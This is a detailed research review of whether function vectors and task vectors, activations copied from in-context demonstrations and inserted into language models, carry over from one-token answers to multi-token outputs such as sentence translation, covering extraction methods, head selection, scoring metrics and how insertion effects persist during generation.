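# Function and task vectors beyond one-word answers: do they carry over to multi-token outputs such as sentence translation?

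## The question: from one-token answers to whole sentences

Function vectors and task vectors are lists of numbers that researchers copy from a language model while it processes a few worked examples of a task, then insert into the same model when it processes a prompt without examples. The model often then does the task. Two groups found this independently in October 2023. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with very short answers, such as the opposite of a word, the capital of a country, or the French for an English noun. But translating a sentence takes dozens of predictions, and a vector that gets the first one right may have little effect on the rest.

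### From a prompt to a prediction

*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical prompt for word translation: "Green → Vert, Red → Rouge, Yellow →". A competent model continues with "Jaune". The prompt never mentions translation or French. The model infers both from the two finished pairs, with no change to its weights (the numbers fixed by training). This ability is called in-context learning, and each finished pair is a demonstration. A prompt with no demonstrations is a zero-shot prompt. It is instructed if it names the task ("Translate from English to French") and uninstructed if it contains only the new word.

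Models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, has 32,000. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes how these models process a token. The model looks up a vector for the token, which in the smallest version has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer adds another vector of the same length to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. In the colour prompt, the relevant vector is the one at the final arrow, where the model predicts "Jaune".

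Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the work of one layer at the last position of the prompt as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of a small network that works on the current position alone, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. Only attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one, so whatever "Vert" and "Rouge" contribute to the answer has to arrive through them. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that Todd and colleagues study closely, has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 in all. The experiments in this field are possible because each layer adds its output to the stream, so a researcher can add a vector too. Insertion means adding a vector to the stream or overwriting the stream with one.

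For an answer longer than one token, the model appends its prediction to the text and predicts again. *In-context Examples Selection for Machine Translation* (2022) gives the rule for translation, in slightly simplified notation, as

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the whole prompt, including the sentence to translate, and $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is everything the model has written so far. This is autoregressive generation, in its greedy form: at each step the model takes the likeliest token. It has no step for going back. A wrong token stays in the text and every later prediction takes it as given.

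### The 2023 finding

If the demonstrations reach the final arrow only through attention heads, then somewhere in the residual stream at that arrow there ought to be a trace of the task itself, separate from the word "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for it directly. They ran a prompt with demonstrations, saved the state of the stream at the last arrow partway up the model, and wrote that state over the arrow of a prompt that held only a new word. The model kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy it had with demonstrations. Without the insertion, the bare word and arrow gave 10 to 20%. The saved state is what they call a task vector. (The name already had another meaning, a difference between two sets of model weights, which plays no part here.)

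Todd and colleagues (2024) used a different method. They identified the attention heads that matter most for in-context learning (ten in GPT-J), averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, and summed the averages into a function vector. Adding these vectors to zero-shot prompts raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only the queries that the model gets right with ten demonstrations. According to their project page, the two preprints appeared on the same day.

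The same English-French vector works for thousands of English words, so it can hardly contain a particular answer such as "jaune". Todd and colleagues describe it as a trigger for a procedure that the model can already carry out. If so, the vector might also work for sentences, because a model that can translate them may only need a signal that translation is wanted. But experiments with one-word answers don't test whether the vector can trigger the translation of a whole sentence.

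### What a longer answer adds

In the one-word experiments, the researcher inserts the vector at the last position of the prompt, reads the prediction at that same position, and compares it with the right answer. Only the model's remaining layers run between the insertion and the prediction.

Sentences are long by this standard. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) counted tokens for 1,000 French sentences and found about 30 to 35 per sentence with six widely used tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), and 52 with the one in Anthropic's recent Claude models. Serval's company has built its own tokenizer, but these counts are for tokenizers built by others. A 25-token sentence is therefore fairly short. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives a rate of 1.60 to 1.71 tokens per word for Llama 3.2 on Portuguese, French and Spanish, so 25 tokens is about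 fifteen words.

Such a sentence needs 25 predictions, and 24 of them happen at positions that did not exist when the model processed the prompt. The researcher can insert the vector again at each new position or rely on the first insertion alone, a choice that does not arise with one-token answers. Extracting the vector is also harder. Lasnier and colleagues point out that in word translation the next token is all or a good part of the answer, so there is an obvious position at which to measure which heads matter. In a sentence, the researcher has to pick the position, which Lasnier and colleagues call the token position problem.

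Translating a sentence also requires abilities that a word-translation test doesn't check. Suppose the model has to translate "The green cars were parked outside" as "Les voitures vertes étaient garées dehors". The colour prompt taught "Green → Vert", but here the adjective has to follow the noun and take a feminine plural ending. "Garées", several tokens later, needs the same ending. The model also has to keep track of which parts of the English it has already translated, and stop after "dehors" instead of adding another sentence.

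Errors could add up over a sentence. If each of 25 predictions were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 25 would be right in about 28% of sentences. This rough estimate is too pessimistic in one way, because a sentence has many good translations and a departure from the expected one need not be a mistake. It also ignores the help that the model gets from its own output, since French is the natural continuation of "Les voitures" with or without a vector. Only experiments on longer outputs can show whether translating with a vector gets harder or easier after the first few tokens.

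### Even one word can be too long

Many words are more than one token long. Llama-2 splits the French verb "photographier", which appears in the word lists of Wendler and colleagues, into "photo" and one or more tokens for "graphier". An experiment that checks only the first token would count "photo" as correct. But "photo" is also an English word, so the result wouldn't show whether the model would have finished the verb, or even whether it was writing French. Wendler and colleagues needed to tell the languages apart, so they dropped words whose first token matched the English version.

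The problem is common. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) gives token counts for 64 French words. Only 20 were single tokens in Llama-3.1-70B, with a mean of 2.03 tokens per word. In Google's Gemma-2-27b, 39 were single tokens and the mean was 1.53. The words were chosen to vary in length, so these are not rates for French in general, but they do show how much token counts differ between models.

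In one of the founding papers, Hendel and colleagues used only single-token outputs "for simplicity" and listed this as a limitation. In the other, Todd and colleagues included longer answers but scored only the first token. Their English-French dataset has 4,705 word pairs, and accuracy on it is the share of queries for which the model's top prediction was the first token of the correct answer.

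In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) still score the first token of each translation. When they inserted a translation vector into Gemma-2-2B with the source word "spoon", one of the tokens that gained most was "cuchar", the front of the Spanish "cuchara". For "shoes", in Tiny Aya, "Schu" gained, presumably as the start of the German "Schuhe". First-token accuracy gives the same credit to any matching first token, but "cuchar" is nearly the whole word and strong evidence that the model was going to produce "cuchara", while "photo" would be much weaker evidence for a particular word.

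### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Function vectors work for translation" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Carrying over can mean that the vector raises the right first token, which is what the one-word experiments measure. Todd and colleagues use a strict test, in which the right token must rank first. Laiyk and colleagues use a weaker one, which measures how far the token climbs in the ranking of the whole vocabulary. They warn that a token that moves from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 shows a large gain but is still far from the top, and that such gains do not directly correspond to translation accuracy or fluency.

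Or it can mean that the vector steers a long output in the right direction, for example by making the text come out in French and stay in French. Todd and colleagues give some suggestive examples. In one, they gave GPT-J an English passage about coming across the word "knight" in a book and looking it up, and inserted the English-French vector at the end of the prompt and at every token after that. The model correctly supplied "chevalier", then continued in French with a sentence that means "I am reading a book, and it is a knight". The vector clearly affected more than the first word. Todd and colleagues remark that it sometimes translates the whole sentence, but in this example the French repeats the English in garbled form.

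The most demanding meaning is that the vector matches the quality that demonstrations or an instruction would give. Testing this requires running the same model on the same sentences with a proper prompt and comparing the translations. An uninstructed prompt is too weak a baseline, because a model given an English sentence without any indication of the task will score close to zero, and almost any push towards French will look like progress. Lasnier and colleagues compare against an instructed prompt and report comparable quality. However, they insert a whole set of vectors, each at its own layer and again at every generated token, so their result does not show that one vector inserted once would do the same.

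In practice, some of these claims can be true when others are false. Lasnier and colleagues describe earlier work by Wang and colleagues (2024) in which translation vectors made wrong-language output rarer but did not improve the translations. A good French translation can also fail the first-token test because it opens with "Ces" where the reference has "Les".

### How researchers score a translation

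Once the output is a sentence, checking it against a single right answer no longer works, and the experiments rely on five scores.

| Score | What it measures | Range | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Overlap of words and short phrases with a reference translation | 0 to 100 | Higher |
| COMET | Quality as estimated by a trained network | About 0 to 1 in recent versions, often multiplied by 100 | Higher |
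| XCOMET | The same, with the likely errors marked | 0 to 1, often multiplied by 100 | Higher |
| MetricX | Severity of errors as estimated by a trained network | 0 to 25 | Lower |
| Target-language accuracy | Share of outputs in the intended language | 0 to 100% | Higher |

For each length from one to four words, BLEU computes the share of word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, a human translation. It combines the four shares by a geometric mean and lowers the score if the output is too short. Say the reference is "Les voitures vertes étaient garées dehors" and the model writes "Les autos vertes étaient garées dehors", which is also correct. Five of its six words match, as do three of five pairs, two of four triples and one of three four-word sequences. The score is about 54 out of 100, so one synonym has lowered it by 46 points. Researchers compute BLEU over a whole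 test set (1,012 sentences per direction for Lasnier and colleagues), so a single mismatch like this matters less, but an excellent translation system still scores far below 100.

COMET, XCOMET and MetricX are meant to penalize legitimate synonyms less. Each is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations to predict the rating a new translation would get, usually from the source sentence, the output and a reference. Lower scores are better on MetricX, unlike the other two, so a fall from 10 to 3 is a large improvement.

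Target-language accuracy uses a separate program to identify the language of each output, for which Lasnier and colleagues use fastText. The score ignores meaning, so a vector that made the model answer every query with the same French sentence would reach 100% on translation into French. Target-language accuracy can therefore support the claim about direction, but a claim about quality also needs one of the other four measures.

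## How the vectors are extracted, and how well they work on one-word answers

Todd and colleagues first tried a crude method. They ran GPT-J on many prompts with antonym demonstrations, averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12, and added that average to the residual stream of a prompt that contained only a new word. GPT-J then gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. The average therefore contains some information about the task, but also everything else the model stores at the last token. To isolate the task information, they turned to the attention heads, the only components that can move information from the demonstrations to the last token.

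### Scoring one head

The prompts have ten demonstrations in a question-and-answer layout ("Q: hot", then "A: cold" on the next line) and end with a new question and a bare "A:". For each task $t$, Todd and colleagues collect a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts, all of which the model answers correctly. They record the output of every head at the last token and average it over the prompts:

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

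The query word changes from prompt to prompt, so most of what depends on a particular word should cancel out, leaving the task and the layout, which the prompts share.

An average doesn't show whether the head matters for the answer. To find out, Todd and colleagues build a second set of prompts, $\tilde{P}_t$, in which they shuffle the answers among the questions, so that "hot" might go with "tiny" and "big" with "cold". The answers are still the right sort of word, but no rule connects them to the questions, and the model usually gives the correct answer a lower probability. They then run the same shuffled prompt again with one change: they overwrite the output of a single head at the last token with its average from the correct prompts. This is activation patching. The gain in the correct answer's probability is the head's indirect effect on that prompt:

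$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to token $y$ right after the prompt $\tilde{p}$, and the sign $:=$ marks the overwritten head. (The C stands for "causal".)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the model gives "Jaune" a probability of 0.08 after the shuffled prompt "Green → Rouge, Red → Vert, Yellow →". Patching one head raises this to 0.14, so the head's indirect effect is 0.06. On two more shuffled translation prompts, patching the same head raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.20 to 0.22 and from 0.10 to 0.11. The head's average for translation is (0.06 + 0.02 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.03. If its average for antonyms is 0.05, its score over the two tasks is 0.04.

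The real score is the same calculation over more tasks and prompts:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \underset{t \in \mathcal{T}}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \Big( \underset{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) \Big)$$

For GPT-J, $\mathcal{T}$ has 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each. Patching each of the 448 heads separately on every prompt takes about 200,000 runs of the model. The strongest head scores roughly 0.053 in GPT-J and roughly 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, so no head has much effect by itself.

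### From ten heads to one vector

Todd and colleagues rank the heads by this score and keep the top ten in GPT-J, because adding more helped little on most tasks. In larger models they keep about the same share, roughly 2% of the heads, which is 20 in the 7B version of Llama 2 and 100 of the 5,120 in the 70B version. The selected heads attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations ("Vert" and "Rouge" in the colour prompt), as one would expect of heads that collect evidence about the task.

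The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of the selected heads' averages, and insertion adds it to the stream at one layer:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} \qquad\qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

The set of heads $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task, and only the averages differ. If the stream had three numbers and two heads had averages of (0.2, 0, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0), the function vector would be their sum, (0.3, 0.3, −0.1). The vector is inserted about a third of the way up, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B, and the model runs as usual from there.

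It is a little surprising that this works, since the heads come from different layers. One of the ten heads used for GPT-J is in layer 24, but its average output is added at layer 9 with the others. Todd and colleagues justify the sum by pointing out that all heads write into the same residual stream and that nearby layers use it in similar ways, though layers 9 and 24 are far apart.

The effect depends heavily on the layer where the vector is inserted. In Llama 2 70B, it drops sharply after layer 48 and is close to zero near the output. This suggests that the later layers do the task and that the vector triggers them. If the vector simply made French words or antonyms more likely, inserting it in the last layers should work about as well as inserting it earlier.

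Antonyms support the same conclusion. Suppose adding a fixed vector $v$ turned the representation of each word into that of its opposite. Then big + $v$ = small and small + $v$ = big, so $2v = 0$ and $v$ would have to be zero, which would leave every word unchanged. Yet a fixed antonym vector does work in the model, so the layers above must do something more complicated with it.

Todd and colleagues also applied the model's output step directly to function vectors to see which tokens scored highest. The top tokens for the singular-plural vector are plural nouns, such as "cards" and "helmets", but those for the English-French vector are mostly nonsense. They then built a substitute vector that matched the original's top 100 tokens almost perfectly. On English-French, the substitute scored 4.8% and the original 44.7%, so the original vector's effect comes mostly from something other than its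 top tokens.

### Overwriting the state instead

Hendel and colleagues skip the search for heads and reuse the whole state of the stream. They think of a prompt with demonstrations as two computations in sequence. The first $L$ layers turn the demonstrations $S$ into a task vector $\theta$, and the remaining layers apply $\theta$ to the query $x$. In symbols,

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

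where $T$ is the full model, $\mathcal{A}$ is the part that computes $\theta$ (not the set of heads above) and $f$ is the part that uses it.

The final arrow also receives information from the query, so a copied state might already contain the answer. Hendel and colleagues therefore extract the state with a dummy query. In their example, they take the state at the last arrow of "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" after layer $L$ and use it to replace the state at the arrow of "Corn →". The model should now produce "Yellow". If the saved state held the answer to its own prompt, the model would produce the colour of plums instead. They also tried blocking the arrow's access to the query during extraction, but this worked poorly.

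Overwriting is more drastic than adding because it erases any information about "Corn" that accumulated at the arrow's position in the first $L$ layers. The later layers have to retrieve it again from the word's own position. The result also depends on choosing a good layer, which Hendel and colleagues did on separate development data. The best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in all the models, despite their different sizes.

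In another experiment, Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA demonstrations that turn a verb into its past tense, but overwrote the state with a task vector for the "-ing" form. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the demonstrations gave the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for upper case, the model followed the vector 77% of the time. So the inserted state can override the demonstrations, at least for one token.

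The two papers report different results for whole states. Todd and colleagues also tested averaged states on their six main tasks, and these raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5%, while Hendel and colleagues kept most of the few-shot accuracy. Much of the gap is probably because Todd and colleagues added the average to the existing state, though the tasks and the choice of layer differed too.

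### The one-word results of 2023

With function vectors, GPT-J reached 57.5% accuracy on the six main tasks, GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) rose from 6.7% to 57.1%, and Llama 2 70B rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These scores exclude queries that the model gets wrong with ten demonstrations, so GPT-J's 57.5% is the share of its few-shot ability that the vector recovers in a prompt without demonstrations. Todd and colleagues found similar results when they counted every query. The models are now three to five years old, and the scores are best read as evidence that the mechanism exists.

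Scores varied widely between tasks. In GPT-J, the vector scored 83.2% on capitals of countries, 70.5% on capitalizing a word, 48.2% on antonyms, 47.0% on plurals, 44.7% on English-French and 19.7% on the past tense. These six average about 52%, and Todd and colleagues do not explain why the headline figure is higher. On 34 further tasks, the averages were 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. The GPT-J vector had hardly any effect on a few of these, including synonyms and the sentiment of film reviews.

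Word translation was one of the weak tasks in GPT-NeoX and, more surprisingly, in Llama 2 70B, which did well on average. In a harder variant, the model sees a list of English words and has to translate the last one. Llama 2 70B did this correctly 84% of the time with ten demonstrations, but only 13% of the time with the function vector. When the task was to give the capital of the last country in a list, the vector scored 91% and the demonstrations 81%. So Llama 2 70B could translate the words, but this way of extracting the vector missed something the task needed. Averaging over tasks may be the cause. At most three of the tasks used to rank the heads are translation tasks, so a head that matters only for translation could rank too low to be included.

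The vectors work much better when the prompt still has demonstrations, even wrong ones. When the demonstrations' answers were shuffled, GPT-J scored 39.1% without a vector and 90.8% with one. A shuffled English-French prompt still shows that the answers are single French words, while a bare prompt does not. The lower scores on bare prompts may come largely from this missing information, and less from the vector failing to convey the rule that links question and answer.

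### Where the single token comes in

The indirect effect compares two probabilities of $y$, which is a single token, so for a longer answer it covers only the first token. This makes no difference for antonyms, because Todd and colleagues kept only pairs in which both words are single tokens. They did not filter the translation pairs this way, so a head's score on a French verb can come from raising the probability of just the verb's first few letters.

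The rest of the procedure relies on the same assumption. A prompt enters the average if the model gets the first answer token right. The average is taken at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts only that token. If a head becomes useful only at the second token, for example to finish a word the model has begun, its contribution isn't measured and the head is left out of the vector.

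Scoring heads only on the answer's first token loses little when the answer is one word. If the answer were "Les voitures vertes étaient garées dehors", every head's score would depend on the probability of "Les". Many French sentences begin with that word, so a head could raise its probability without contributing anything about green cars. The head that later puts "vertes" after the noun would score zero. Lasnier and colleagues deal with the same token position problem quite differently.

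Shuffling also biases the method towards heads that carry the link between question and answer, and away from heads that carry the output language. Suppose a head carries only the information that the answer should be French. The answers in a shuffled English-French prompt are still French, so the head's output is about the same as in a correct prompt. Patching it therefore changes little, and its indirect effect is close to zero however important the head is. A bare prompt doesn't indicate the output language, which is a large part of the information the model needs for whole sentences.

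### Which heads carry the task

Before 2023, researchers usually explained in-context learning by induction heads, which are a different kind of component. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes that token more likely to come next. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. Still, the typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the two properties are correlated.

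Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy far more than disabling induction heads. When they disabled induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, models above a billion parameters did about as well as with random heads disabled. The damage attributed to induction heads in earlier experiments therefore probably came from the few that were also function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through training and found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads, while none change in the other direction.

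The ranking reverses on a measure used in some earlier work, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of an ordinary text than the 50th. On that measure, disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the difference shrank as models grew. Which heads matter therefore depends on what is measured, and a ranking based on the first answer token may be a poor guide to the heads a model uses twenty tokens later.

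A method from September 2026 finds heads without any patching. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, first estimate what each head would normally write at a given token, such as a colon, from its average attention patterns over a large body of text. They call this estimate the mean field. They subtract it from the head's average output at the final colon of the task prompts:

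$$r_{\ell j} = \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} - \hat{a}_{\ell j}$$

The function vector uses the heads with the longest difference vectors $r_{\ell j}$, which are the heads that behave most unusually on the task. This method requires only one run per prompt, with no shuffled prompts and no correct answer to score.

On GPT-J, the new selection picked four to seven of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues had found, and the resulting vectors worked equally well. But on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the two methods agreed on only two or three heads in ten, and neither was reliably better. The table gives the share of correct answers when both methods simply add up the heads' average outputs.

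| Task (Gemma-2-2B, zero-shot) | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by mean field |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Capital of a country | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Language of a country | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Currency of a country | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| English-French | 0.00 | 0.38 |

Each figure comes from 120 answers, so the difference between 0.27 and 0.40 is only suggestive, but the gaps for capitals and translation are far too large to be chance. Patching alone would have led us to conclude wrongly that Gemma-2-2B has no function vector for word translation. Averaging over tasks can't explain this error, because Adler and colleagues ran the patching separately for each task. So I think a failed vector, for a word or a sentence, is weak evidence about the model until someone has tried other heads.

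Adler and colleagues also tried GPT-2 small, which has only 144 heads. With a vector for capitals, built from the differences $r_{\ell j}$, the model named a capital city on all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. The vector had fixed only the kind of answer. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, similarly distinguish heads that recognize the set of possible answers from heads that pick the correct one. They argue that vectors built from the first group help because a model without demonstrations mainly lacks the set of possible answers. Most of their tasks have a handful of labels, such as "positive" and "negative", so extending this explanation to translation is speculative. If it does extend, a vector could make a model write French without making it translate the source sentence.

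### Vectors from instructions and from other prompts

People usually request a translation with an instruction rather than ten examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". An instruction has no example answers to shuffle, so they used random token sequences, Wikipedia passages and instructions for other tasks as uninformative prompts, all with a similar probability to the original instruction. Otherwise they followed the method of Todd and colleagues, including the score on the answer's first token.

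In the best models, the instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. They worked better in models further trained to follow instructions than in base models. The instruction vectors and the demonstration vectors came from mostly different heads. In the two 3-billion-parameter Llama models, seven heads were in both the top 20 for demonstrations and the top 20 for instructions, and in the two 8-billion-parameter models, four were. Inserting both vectors together usually beat inserting either one, but in some models inserting the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt do not share a common task representation. A translation vector taken from examples is therefore only one of the internal representations that can make a model translate.

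The vectors transfer better between layouts. Todd and colleagues extracted vectors from their question-and-answer prompts and inserted them into prompts with 20 other layouts, such as "input: … output: …". GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy rose from 6.2% to 40.0% on average, though results varied widely between layouts.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, ran a much larger test with 12 tasks, six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and eight wordings per task. He computes each vector by subtracting the average state on prompts without demonstrations from the average state on prompts with them, rather than by summing head outputs. For most tasks in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a vector from one wording did nearly as well in another. Antonyms went from 73.8% to 74.4% and capitals from 66.5% to 63.2%. English-Spanish fell the most, from 83.3% to 65.6%, which Nadaf attributes mainly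 to a few wordings that gave poor vectors to begin with.

Word translation was one of the best tasks in that model, at 83.3%, in contrast to the 2023 results. The figures are hard to compare, however. Nadaf reports each vector's result at its best layer and strength, multiplying the vector by up to five. His test prompts also contain a keyword for the task, as in "The opposite of X is", which makes them closer to instructed prompts than to a bare word and an arrow. He also scores answers differently, counting an answer to an English-Spanish query as correct if the expected word appears anywhere in the next five tokens. The model can therefore write a token or two first, but it has to write the whole word.

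## What happens after the first token

Suppose a researcher inserts an English-French vector at the final arrow of a prompt and the model predicts "Les". The model appends "Les" and makes its next prediction at a new position, where the vector has not been inserted. The vector can affect this prediction only through attention, because the insertion changed what the model stores at the arrow, or through the text, which now includes "Les". The researcher can also insert the vector again at every new position, but this creates other difficulties.

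### Through attention

Each attention head computes two vectors from the residual stream at every position. The key determines how strongly later positions attend to this one, and the value is what they receive from it. Models store keys and values so that they don't have to recompute them for each new token. Leaving out some scaling, the output of one head at position $t$ is

$$a_t = \sum_{i \le t} w_{ti}\, V h_i, \qquad w_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot K h_i)}{\sum_{s \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot K h_s)}$$

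Here $h_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ just below the head's layer, $K$ and $V$ are weight matrices, and $q_t$ is a vector that the head computes from the current position. The weights $w_{ti}$ sum to one.

Adding a vector $v$ at the last prompt position $p$ turns $h_p$ into $h_p + v$. In the next layer up, the stored key becomes $K h_p + K v$ and the stored value becomes $V h_p + V v$. If the attention weight $w_{tp}$ from a later position $t$ to $p$ stayed the same, the head's output at $t$ would shift by $w_{tp} V v$. The shift is harder to write down in higher layers, because the layers in between have already transformed the altered stream. The change is permanent, since each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so later tokens cannot alter the keys and values stored at $p$. In GPT-J, adding the vector at layer 9 of 28 changes the stored keys and values only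 in roughly the upper two-thirds of the model.

How much this matters depends on the weight $w_{tp}$. Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens and a head attends equally to every position. When the model predicts the second output token, the altered position gets 1/21 of the weight, or 4.8%. By the 25th token, this has fallen to 1/44, or 2.3%. Real heads are far more selective, and a head that attends to task information could put most of its weight on the altered position at every step. The architecture therefore allows the effect to last, but it could also fade as the output grows.

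A new position can also receive the effect only in layers above the one where the vector was inserted. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors do almost nothing when inserted in the upper layers, so the heads that fetch the information would have to be fairly low, just above the insertion layer.

With real demonstrations in the prompt, heads can attend to "Vert" and "Rouge" again at each new position and recompute the task representation. After a single vector insertion, the only task information apart from the model's own output is at one position.

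### Through the text

Once "Les" is in the text, the model is likely to continue in French, however "Les" got there. A researcher could type it at the end of an ordinary prompt and see much the same effect. The text also helps the model finish a word it has begun. After "cuchar", for example, few continuations other than "a" make sense.

But the text generated so far constrains the language of the output much more than its meaning. "Les voitures" could begin a translation of the sentence about green cars or a story about cars in general. To keep translating, the model also needs information that the rest of the output should match the source sentence, and two French words don't provide it.

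If the effect through attention is weak, a single insertion should produce output that starts correctly and stays in French for a while, then stops following the source sentence. A switch back to English is most likely where the text allows one, such as after a name or a full stop. There is no special reason to expect repetition, because the vector does not act directly on later positions. Demonstrations show that an answer is one sentence followed by a new line, but a bare prompt doesn't. Unless the vector also carries that information, the model may well add another French sentence instead of stopping.

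### The same push at every step

With repeated insertion, the researcher adds the vector at the last prompt position and at every position after it:

$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + v \qquad \text{for every } t \ge p$$

This should prevent most drift in language. The vector also changes the keys and values stored at each of these positions, so later tokens are affected by the vector directly and can also attend to a growing number of altered positions.

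The vector $v$ is the same whether the model has written nothing, half the sentence or all of it. Todd and colleagues take their averages at the position where the model is about to produce the first token of an answer. If $v$ partly encodes the start of an answer, adding it mid-sentence pushes the model to start again, and the model may repeat words it has already translated. At the final full stop, the push to translate is still as strong as it was at the beginning. The rest of the residual stream contains information about what the model has written, which may outweigh the push, depending on the strength of the vector.

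Some evidence supports these concerns. In *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found more repetition errors, in which a string recurs until the end of the generation, when they added translation vectors to Chinese-English prompts with one demonstration. Lasnier and colleagues multiplied their vectors by various factors and got the best translations with factors between 0.5 and 3, but too large a factor could break the model altogether.

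Their experiments provide little evidence about stopping. They limited each output to 100 tokens, enough for about three French sentences of ordinary length. When they searched for important heads, they also left out the prediction after the last token of the reference translation, which is where a model has to stop. They excluded it because it begins a new sentence with an unclear connection to the task.

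### Which schedule researchers have used

Most experiments insert the vector once and score a single prediction, so they cannot show whether the effect lasts. An experiment on a different kind of vector illustrates this limitation. In *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, Wang and Koehn (2026) built vectors from internal features that are active mainly in one language. They added each vector only at the last prompt position and had Gemma-3-12B choose between candidate labels by their next-token scores. Average accuracy on a commonsense benchmark in nine languages rose from 54.5% to 65.8%.

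On validation data, inserting the vector at layer 6 gave a gain of 13.9 percentage points, nearly the same as the 13.4 from inserting it at layer 47. But layer 47 is the model's last, with no attention heads above it, so a vector inserted there leaves the stored keys and values unchanged and can affect later tokens only by changing the first one. A vector inserted at layer 6 changes the keys and values in about 40 layers. The two would probably behave very differently on longer answers, which Wang and Koehn had no need to test.

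The table lists the main schedules. It includes a 2025 study by Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which most of the rest of this section discusses.

| Where the vector goes in | Who did this | What they scored |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token, once | Hendel and colleagues; Todd and colleagues, main experiments | One output token |
| Last prompt token, once, in the final layer | Wang and Koehn | Next-token scores of candidate labels |
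| Last prompt token, once | Li and colleagues | Answers of one to five words or short phrases |
| A comma inside the answer | Li and colleagues | The next answer and any others |
| Last prompt token and every new token | Todd and colleagues, free text | Whether the right word appears within five or ten tokens |
| Every generated token, with many vectors, each at its own layer | Lasnier and colleagues | Whole translated sentences |

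The last two rows may describe the same positions, since the model predicts the first generated token at the last prompt token. One could also insert the vector at all input positions and then at every new token. This would be more invasive than the other options because it would also alter the states of the source words, which the translation depends on.

### Free text from GPT-J

Todd and colleagues looked beyond the first token in one set of experiments. They gave GPT-J the opening of an ordinary English sentence, which included a test word, and let the model continue it. They inserted a function vector at layer 9, at the last token of the opening and at every new token. They counted a completion as correct if the right word appeared within the first five new tokens.

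| Opening (x is the test word) | Antonym, no vector | Antonym, with vector | French, no vector | French, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% | 0.0% | 51.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% | 0.1% | 41.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| A sentence about finding "x" in a book and looking it up, which breaks off just before the definition | 2.7% | 46.0% | 0.1% | 45.6% |
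| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% | 0.3% | 44.2% |

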